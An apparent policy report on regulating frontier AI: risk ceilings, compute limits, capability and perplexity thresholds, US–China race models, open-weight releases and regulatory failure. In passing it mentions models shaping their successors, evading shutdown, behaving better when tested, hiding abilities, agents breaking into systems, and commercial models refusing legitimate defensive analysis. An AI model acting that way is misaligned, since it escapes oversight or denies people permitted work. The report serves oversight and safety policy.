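To enforce a risk ceiling, somebody has to estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside assessors the same access as a company's employees. Each assessor would estimate the risk from that company's operations over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

The choice of average could decide whether a company passes. Suppose three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 4 percent. The mean, about 1.6 percent, breaks a 1 percent cap, but the median, 0.5 percent, does not. Experience would be slow to show who was right, because by the rule of three it would take 300 months without a catastrophe to confirm that the risk was below 1 percent a month. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can calculate tiny probabilities from the failure rates of parts that they have tested for millions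 of hours.

Companies would also press the assessors for low estimates. A hostile government could use high estimates to punish a company, which would struggle to prove bias because the estimates are a matter of judgement. The AI Futures Project accepts these objections but still considers a well-run risk cap the best of its options because, unlike a limit on computing power, a cap rewards safety itself. For example, a company that catches a model trying to shape its successor could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing the model or by switching to a less efficient design that people can inspect more easily.

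Catastrophe also needs to be defined carefully. The death of a billion people would be an unmistakable sign that AI has taken over, but by then governments may have lost the power to respond. The AI Futures Project finds earlier signs more promising, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, though it concedes that these are vaguer and harder to agree on. Ideally, it would set several ceilings, for harms ranging from catastrophe to extinction.

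A regulator can build in a safety margin by requiring the highest credible estimate, instead of the average, to stay below the cap. In the example, the company would have to persuade the assessor who said 4 percent to lower that estimate, or make its operations safer. This rule gives one alarmed assessor a lot of power, so the regulator should make assessors publish their reasoning and let others challenge it.

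### Limits on speed

The AI Futures Project presents the risk cap as the hardest of four options to carry out. The simplest is a temporary pause, which would be a stopgap until other rules were ready. A government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the work done with the safety share. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be giving it away to its competitors. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so the project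 would start the safety share at about 5 percent and raise it once the system worked.

The remaining option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. At the rate METR measured, a model that old would have a time horizon less than a fifth as long as the newest model's. This rule slows progress most when progress is fastest, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept it because they would expect it to change little.

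All three rules are easier to check than a probability, but they are only loosely related to danger. A constant limit on computing power also provides most of its extra time early, when models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater and better AI could help with safety research.

### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline together

A government that caps risk may also have to cap delay, because a rival could catch up. The AI Futures Project thinks China would catch up in about a year if US development stopped. Gan (2026) asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a government can promise both limits before it knows how productive safety research is.

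In the model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard at any moment is

(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard. To meet the ceiling by the end, the lab needs at least

ln(*h*/*c*) / (*a* × *v*) months

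Here *h* is the hazard of running the final model without any safety knowledge, and *c* is the ceiling. The lab can add at most *v* of safety knowledge per month, if it uses all its computing power for safety research. The unknown *a* is the true productivity of that research as a multiple of the assumed productivity.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's example. The final model's hazard is 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. (A hazard rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.) The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs about 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the lab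 has 30. Both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as assumed.

A lab that does only safety research would meet that minimum but never build the final model, so Gan constructs a plan that meets the minimum and still builds the model. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so it can keep to the original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety research.

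Both promises hold under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At exactly 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed and the assumed productivity. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, because they get nothing for the first 30 months. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed value, another version of the plan would reduce this loss to 4.1 percent, again with an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is not known whether any plan would work.

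Gan points out that these inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project guessed both the 75 and the 40 percent, and Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from the gap between them. The plan also assumes that safety lessons from early models will still work on much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless along the way, safety research would have to be more productive than assumed for the plan to work. The useful part of the result is the method, which a regulator can use to decide what evidence to look for.

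By the same formula, a ceiling ten times lower would require at least 27 of the 30 months, and productivity of at least 0.9. If the three companies together had to meet the nuclear reactor benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year, the lab would need at least 54 months of safety research at the assumed productivity. On these assumptions, no lab could meet that benchmark within the deadline.

A monthly ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk. A hazard that stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plan's total risk is much lower because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end. A legislator who cares about total risk should therefore set a limit for the whole period. To keep the total below 10 percent over 30 months, for example, three companies would have to average about 0.12 percent each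 per month.

### When the delay helps

A risk ceiling limits risk but allows the delay to grow. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling that causes a 12-month delay at the assumed productivity of safety research causes a 25-month delay if that research is half as productive. Fixed shares of computing power instead set the delay in advance and allow the risk to vary.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because people live with dangerous models for longer. In that case, minimum shares for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario, and a rule that only older models may do AI research would raise it by 16.8.

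Pausing early works better here than pausing late, even though three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. Knowledge gained early protects people from everything that follows, and it is safer to wait while models are weak. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power of the lab's capability researchers moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Bostrom's advice to hurry first and slow down later does better only under other assumptions. For example, if stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge were lost, the best time to pause would be after about nine months. Even then, a regulator with a strict monthly ceiling might have to reject that date, since a later pause can't undo an earlier breach.

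Some safety research can be done without delaying development if customers give up the computing power for it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that this could cut a 75 percent risk to 51 percent, or a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of their services during development, mostly early on. This protects much less than the year-long plan, but it suits a government that will not accept any delay.

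### Capability thresholds in company policies

Leading developers already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

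With a capability threshold, officials don't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Testers can check whether a model gives novices useful help with a weapon, and if it does, the safeguards apply. Someone still has to decide which abilities are dangerous and whether the safeguards are good enough.

The main weakness of capability thresholds is that people may notice one only after a model has crossed it. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without waiting for proof that the model had crossed a threshold. It went further in an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, announcing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. That threshold applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic based its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on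 what we have observed from current models".

Acting on forecasts makes sense when safeguards take months to prepare. But forecasts are easier to skew than test results, and a less careful company could delay safeguards by predicting slower progress. Even Anthropic may have acted late. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. If they had, the announcement came almost four months later, which is longer than time horizons take to double at the rate METR measured.

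Legislators could have the same trouble deciding when to start limiting speed. The AI Futures Project would start imposing aggressive limits at roughly the point when companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They warn that by the time people agree it has happened, AI may have passed even more dangerous milestones.

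A safety margin can make up for slow tests and slow preparation. If an ability doubles every *D* months, and it may take *m* months to notice that a model has passed the trigger and to put safeguards in place, then

trigger = dangerous level / 2^(*m*/*D*)

Suppose models become dangerous when their time horizon reaches 1,000 hours, a figure invented for this example. Testers check every two months, safeguards take six months to build, and time horizons double every 3.6 months. Work on safeguards should then be triggered at about 214 hours, because the horizon could keep growing for eight months before they are ready. If the measured horizon might also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the trigger falls to about 93 hours. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, so at this rate they would reach 93 hours in a little over six months.

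A larger margin means that developers must apply safeguards to more models that would have been harmless. This unnecessary burden is small if the safeguard is protecting a model's weights from theft, but large if it is stopping the model's development. A regulator could therefore set an early trigger for the less burdensome safeguards and a later one for the more burdensome ones.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

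Thresholds are hard to compare when each company uses its own tests, and models soon become too capable for those tests to measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a measure that companies could share.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good results. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

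The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and that models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

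*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's central proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A general measure is attractive because, unlike a test for a particular ability, it does not require anyone to guess the next danger.

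Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised several objections. The most serious is that pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that the later model o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss. A cap on loss at that level would have allowed the whole improvement. It would also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous, and to use the time to find better ways of training.

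Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue despite a cap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as ability at the frontier of those models (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to them, and companies under a cap would probably try harder to improve models in other ways.

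Kaplan also objected that the companies' figures are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models also split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.50, so the second looks far more advanced. Assessors could solve both problems by testing every model on the same hidden text and measuring loss per character.

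Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it looks extremely weak. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could inspect the training methods and data. They could also train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

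Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. If the limit ended or somebody broke it, progress could then jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would set a first standard that people could improve. That seems right, but these weaknesses make perplexity better suited to an alarm than to a ceiling. Either a loss of 0.70 or a set score on a broader index of ability could trigger outside tests. A company that avoided the loss trigger but relied on reinforcement learning would then still set off the alarm through the index.

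### Who checks the limit

Each of these limits depends on someone other than the developer checking it. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman names an outside verifier, but Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators who work inside the companies. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic shows this is feasible, although a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants.

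Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if the assessors don't finish in time. In June the Institute for Security and Technology criticised a framework that required a government test before release but let the developer go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. Such a rule works only if the agency has the capacity to finish its tests on time.

If developers had to wait for test results before releasing a model, a shortage of testers would cause delays rather than unchecked releases, and companies would have a reason to want a well-staffed agency. They could fund the agency through fees, as drug makers do. The agency should choose the assessors itself, so that no company can pick a lenient one.

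## How guardrails fail: rivals, evasion, capture and outdated rules

A government can set a sensible limit on AI and enforce it well at home, and still make nobody safer because a rival country ignores it. People may also get the restricted ability from another source. The rule may serve the companies that helped to write it, or describe technology that developers no longer use. A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. For example, limiting AI to a few companies makes evasion harder, but it also makes it easier for those companies to shape the rules in their own favor.

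### Why rivals race when both would rather pause

Two countries can both prefer a joint pause and still race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with invented values. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and they share control equally unless only one of them races. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each cell gives country A's payoff and then country B's.

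| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1.0 each, although they could have had 2.5 each by both pausing.

A guardrail in only one country can raise the total risk. Gan simulated a leading country with a rival six months behind. A monthly risk ceiling on the leader lowered its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but raised the total risk of a catastrophe from either country from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slowed the leader late in development, so the rival caught up when both had very dangerous models. When the leader instead limited capability research to 5 percent of its computing power throughout and used 25 percent for safety, the total risk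 fell to 41 percent.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final model, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. With a joint pause of 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent under this assumption and 79 percent without it.

A country that pauses alone still has some time before a rival catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in about six months. In Gan's simulation, a rival that starts six months behind takes about a year, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader and gradually runs out of things to copy. Halving the rate of copying, for instance through better security, adds about three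 months.

### Whether fear of catastrophe stops the race

One might expect countries to stop racing if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared catastrophe has no such effect. Suppose a country spends *I* to deploy advanced AI. With probability π the AI is safe and the country wins a prize *V*. Otherwise every country suffers a loss *D*. The expected payoff from deploying first is

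π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

If the rival deploys first and takes the whole prize, the country still suffers its share of any catastrophe:

−(1 − π)*D*

Deploying first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*. The loss *D* drops out because the country bears it either way.

In an example with a prize of 100, a deployment cost of 10, an 80 percent chance of safety and a loss of 1,000 if the AI is unsafe, deploying first is worth −130 and letting the rival deploy is worth −200. Each country therefore rushes to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. If the loss is ten times larger, the payoffs are −1,930 and −2,000, so the advantage of going first is still 70. Tan calls the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and with the larger loss it extends to about 2,500.

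Mistrust makes the race worse. If a country thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 120. This extra incentive grows with *D*, so a smaller disaster that alerts everyone to the danger could speed up the race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses to work on safety causes none if it wins, and it may still win. Let a safe win be worth 1, complete subordination to the rival 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. If two equally capable countries are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, racing against a paused rival raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The model's formulas then give these choices:

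| Loss from a catastrophe (*C*) | Best choice for each country |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the rival pauses, race if it races |
| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

If two countries fear a large enough loss, pausing is in each one's own interest. When the feared loss is moderate, each needs only to trust that the other will pause too. If their abilities are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

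Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about what a country can change by holding back. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that the danger is the same whoever deploys. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on the winner's precautions. In their model, one country's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent even if the other races, and a joint pause eliminates the danger.

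Neither assumption holds in general. Assuming that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe is very optimistic, and assuming that the rival will always deploy excludes an agreement from the start. Tan's model better fits the last weeks of a race, when both countries have a system almost ready. The other model fits an earlier period, when governments can still choose how much safety work to do. Roussel and colleagues point to opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that people fear a catastrophe more than they used to. The polls and institutes are evidence of concern, but they do not show that any government puts the loss above 1.6. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

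In both models, it helps to make second place less terrible. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the thresholds in the table fall to 0.8 and 5.9. In Tan's example, countries would wait as long as is best for everyone only if the runner-up received at least 49 percent of the prize. Before anyone knows how large the risk is, countries could promise by treaty to share AI's benefits, but a country that had just won complete dominance might not keep that promise.

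Tan also proposes that developers post a deposit before deploying AI and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice the loss from a catastrophe, which nobody could pay, but this calculation assumes that developers lose the deposit only if the AI proves unsafe. If they lost it for any uncertified release, a deposit of just over 70 would be enough in the example. A government could demand a deposit from companies, but no authority could collect one from a superpower.

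### What an agreement has to verify

Monitoring can make a joint pause worth keeping. In Gan's payoff table, a country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time, and 1.0 if the other country notices and resumes the race. If *q* is the chance of timely detection, cheating does not pay as long as

3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* ≤ 2.5, so *q* ≥ 32 percent

Inspectors therefore need to catch only about one violation in three to deter a government with these payoffs. But a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three, so countries that fear even a single breach need much better monitoring.

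Inspectors also have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on. Companies keep adding chips, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to overtake the frozen leader, but only 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Faster detection costs more, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These limits depend on the example's invented payoffs, but the time available for detection would shrink under any payoffs because the stock of chips keeps growing. An agreement that also slowed this growth would last longer.

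Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Governments would track AI chips and inspect data centres, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

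That chip limit would work much better against large training runs than small ones. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years for a run of 10^24 operations, but only a week for one of 10^22. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, which inspectors would find harder to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up benefits, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also see no political will for it yet.

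Actual diplomacy is far more modest. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They planned to use it to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In speeches in November, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). None of this limits AI development, but shared tests and a working alert channel would be useful to any later agreement that did.

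### Whom withholding a model delays

Restricting a model delays only people who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the model's weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A small hospital's security staff may have none of these options.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the difference. If a group finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years, and so would gain something new from the model's release, is e^(−λ*t*). The rates below are illustrative.

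| Group | Rate per year (λ) | Chance of having no substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Almost 100% |

At these rates, withholding the model delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it delays opportunistic attackers most. If sophisticated attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, the figures would be 82 percent for those attackers and 22 percent for defenders, and the case for withholding would be much stronger. A regulator therefore has to ask which attackers it is worried about.

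Restrictions can hinder defenders even in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The company finished the analysis on its own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). A vetted emergency service for defenders could have met the same need, so this case doesn't show that developers should publish every model.

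A regulator can also give selected defenders a head start before a public release. This works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the release. If defenders do so at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. Suppose defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and λ is 0.95. A three-month head start then succeeds 42 percent of the time and a one-year head start 70 percent. If defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, even an unlimited head start succeeds just 11 percent of the time. The regulator should therefore tie the length of the head start to repairs that defenders have actually installed.

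No single policy on openness suits every model. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, permanently controlled access in 18 percent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. With narrower or wider ranges, controlled access was best in 8 to 32 percent of combinations.

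### Why nobody can undo a release of weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block an account, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, other people can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model where the company can't see it. A court can order the company to delete its own copy, but the court can't find all the others. China's rules for public AI services likewise give its government no power to recall copies abroad.

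Keeping a model private is much easier to reverse than publishing it, because the company can still publish it next year. But waiting is less useful once similar models are available elsewhere. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Not everyone who downloads a public model can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Safeguards are worth including because they stop some casual misuse, even though experts can remove them. But chips get cheaper and people make smaller versions of models, so a regulator should not count on either barrier lasting.

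### Rules written by incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Large AI companies can bear fixed costs more easily than small ones, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology well enough to draft a rule. Commey adds that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income and its hold over customers, whether or not it makes anyone safer. The developer may therefore want more restriction than is good for society.

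Companies can also profit from too little restriction. A company that publishes its model's weights may attract customers to its other products or undercut a competitor, while other people are harmed by misuse. Opposition to a guardrail is therefore no less self-interested than support for it, and a rule can prevent a disaster even if it enriches whoever proposed it.

A legislator can check whether a proposal constrains the company that wrote it at least as much as its smaller rivals. Publishing the drafts that companies submit and funding independent researchers to criticise them also help.

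### Regulators' mistakes and false confidence

Officials can demand evidence from a company that its model is safe without being able to build a safe one themselves, but they need enough experts to recognise bad evidence. Critics object that officials know too little about AI to regulate it well. Scher and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If even the best experts cannot judge whether a system is safe, a licence means little, and the regulator should refuse to grant one or limit the harm the system could do.

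Officials may also fear blame for only one kind of mistake. Journalists can name the people killed by a product an agency approved, but hardly anyone knows who died because the agency delayed a product that would have saved them. Suppose a wrong approval does 50 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. The agency should then refuse whenever the chance of danger is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. An official who expects 1,000 times as much blame for a wrong approval as for a wrong refusal would refuse above about 0.1 percent.

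With AI, officials could just as easily have the opposite bias, toward approval. An official who blocks a popular model faces angry companies and politicians immediately, while a catastrophe may come years after the official has left. An agency can counter both biases by publishing the consequences it expects if each decision turns out to be wrong, and by having outsiders review a sample of its approvals as well as its refusals.

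Passing a test can make people too confident in a model. In the licensing example with 200 models, tests caught 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and passed 171 harmless ones. A model that passes therefore has a 1 in 172 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 20 before the test. But if customers use the model ten times as much because it passed, and harm grows in proportion to use, the expected harm is slightly greater than for an untested model. If the tests caught only half of the dangerous models, perhaps because some models behave better when they recognise a test, the expected harm would be almost six times that of an untested model.

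Passing a test does not prove that a model is safe, but testing is still useful. With the same amount of use, the better test cuts the risk by almost nine-tenths. A certificate should state what the testers looked for, how often they would have missed it and how widely people may use the model before the next test.

### Rules that go out of date

Laws often define powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, because officials can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26.

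Fixed thresholds become less accurate over time. Developers keep getting the same ability from less computing power, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. If the amount needed halved every eight months, an ability that takes 8 × 10^24 operations today would take only 10^24 in two years, and a legislature would have to cut its threshold to an eighth to keep covering the same models. Meanwhile, companies spend more on training, so more models that are harmless by the standards of the day exceed the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit of 10^24 partly because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, and they would let the coalition change it later.

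Legislation usually moves more slowly than AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its duties on general-purpose models took effect more than four years later. Treaty deadlines can also become obsolete. In Gan's example, a rule requires inspectors to detect cheating within ten months, which would be fast enough at the start of a pause but too slow a year later.

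Legislators can plan for rules becoming outdated by deciding in advance when to end, review or change them. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A scheduled review requires officials to reconsider the rule, and an automatic trigger changes it when a measurement reaches a stated level.

| Clause | If nobody acts | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
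| Sunset | The rule ends | Burdensome rules against dangers that may prove small | Political deadlock can end a rule that people still need |
| Scheduled review | The rule stays as it is | Rules whose effects appear slowly | Officials may review the rule and change nothing |
| Automatic trigger | The rule changes | Fast-growing dangers that people can measure | Companies can manipulate the measurement |

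The US law that lets the FDA collect fees from drug makers expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and Congress has renewed it every time since 1992. Drug companies and patients both want it to continue. A guardrail that powerful companies dislike might not be renewed as easily. If deadlock had a 10 percent chance of blocking each renewal, a rule that expired every two years would have a 59 percent chance of surviving five renewals over ten years.

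A guardrail against irreversible harm should therefore tighten automatically but loosen only after a review. To keep a false alarm from tightening the rule permanently, the tighter version could lapse after, say, 90 days unless the regulator confirmed it and published its reasons. Sunset clauses make more sense for emergency powers and for costly limits on ordinary uses, where people could repair the damage from a lapse.

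Several signs suggest that a regulator should tighten a guardrail:

- abilities are growing faster than the rule assumed;
- a model has escaped its controls or hidden what it did, even if nobody was hurt;
- people can now remove a safeguard that used to hold;
- defenders have not installed the protection that a delay was meant to allow;
- a rival could break an agreement and overtake the others before inspectors noticed.

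Others suggest loosening it:

- the attackers it targets already have equally good substitutes, and it mainly delays defenders;
- outside reviewers find that most of its refusals were mistakes;
- safeguards have held through many independent attacks and a gradual expansion of use;
- another guardrail now gives the same protection at a lower cost.

The same news can justify relaxing one protection and strengthening another. If a foreign company publishes a model as capable as one that a government is withholding, the restriction at home protects people less, so the government may want to relax it. But more attackers now have access to those capabilities, so hospitals, banks and power companies also need stronger defences.
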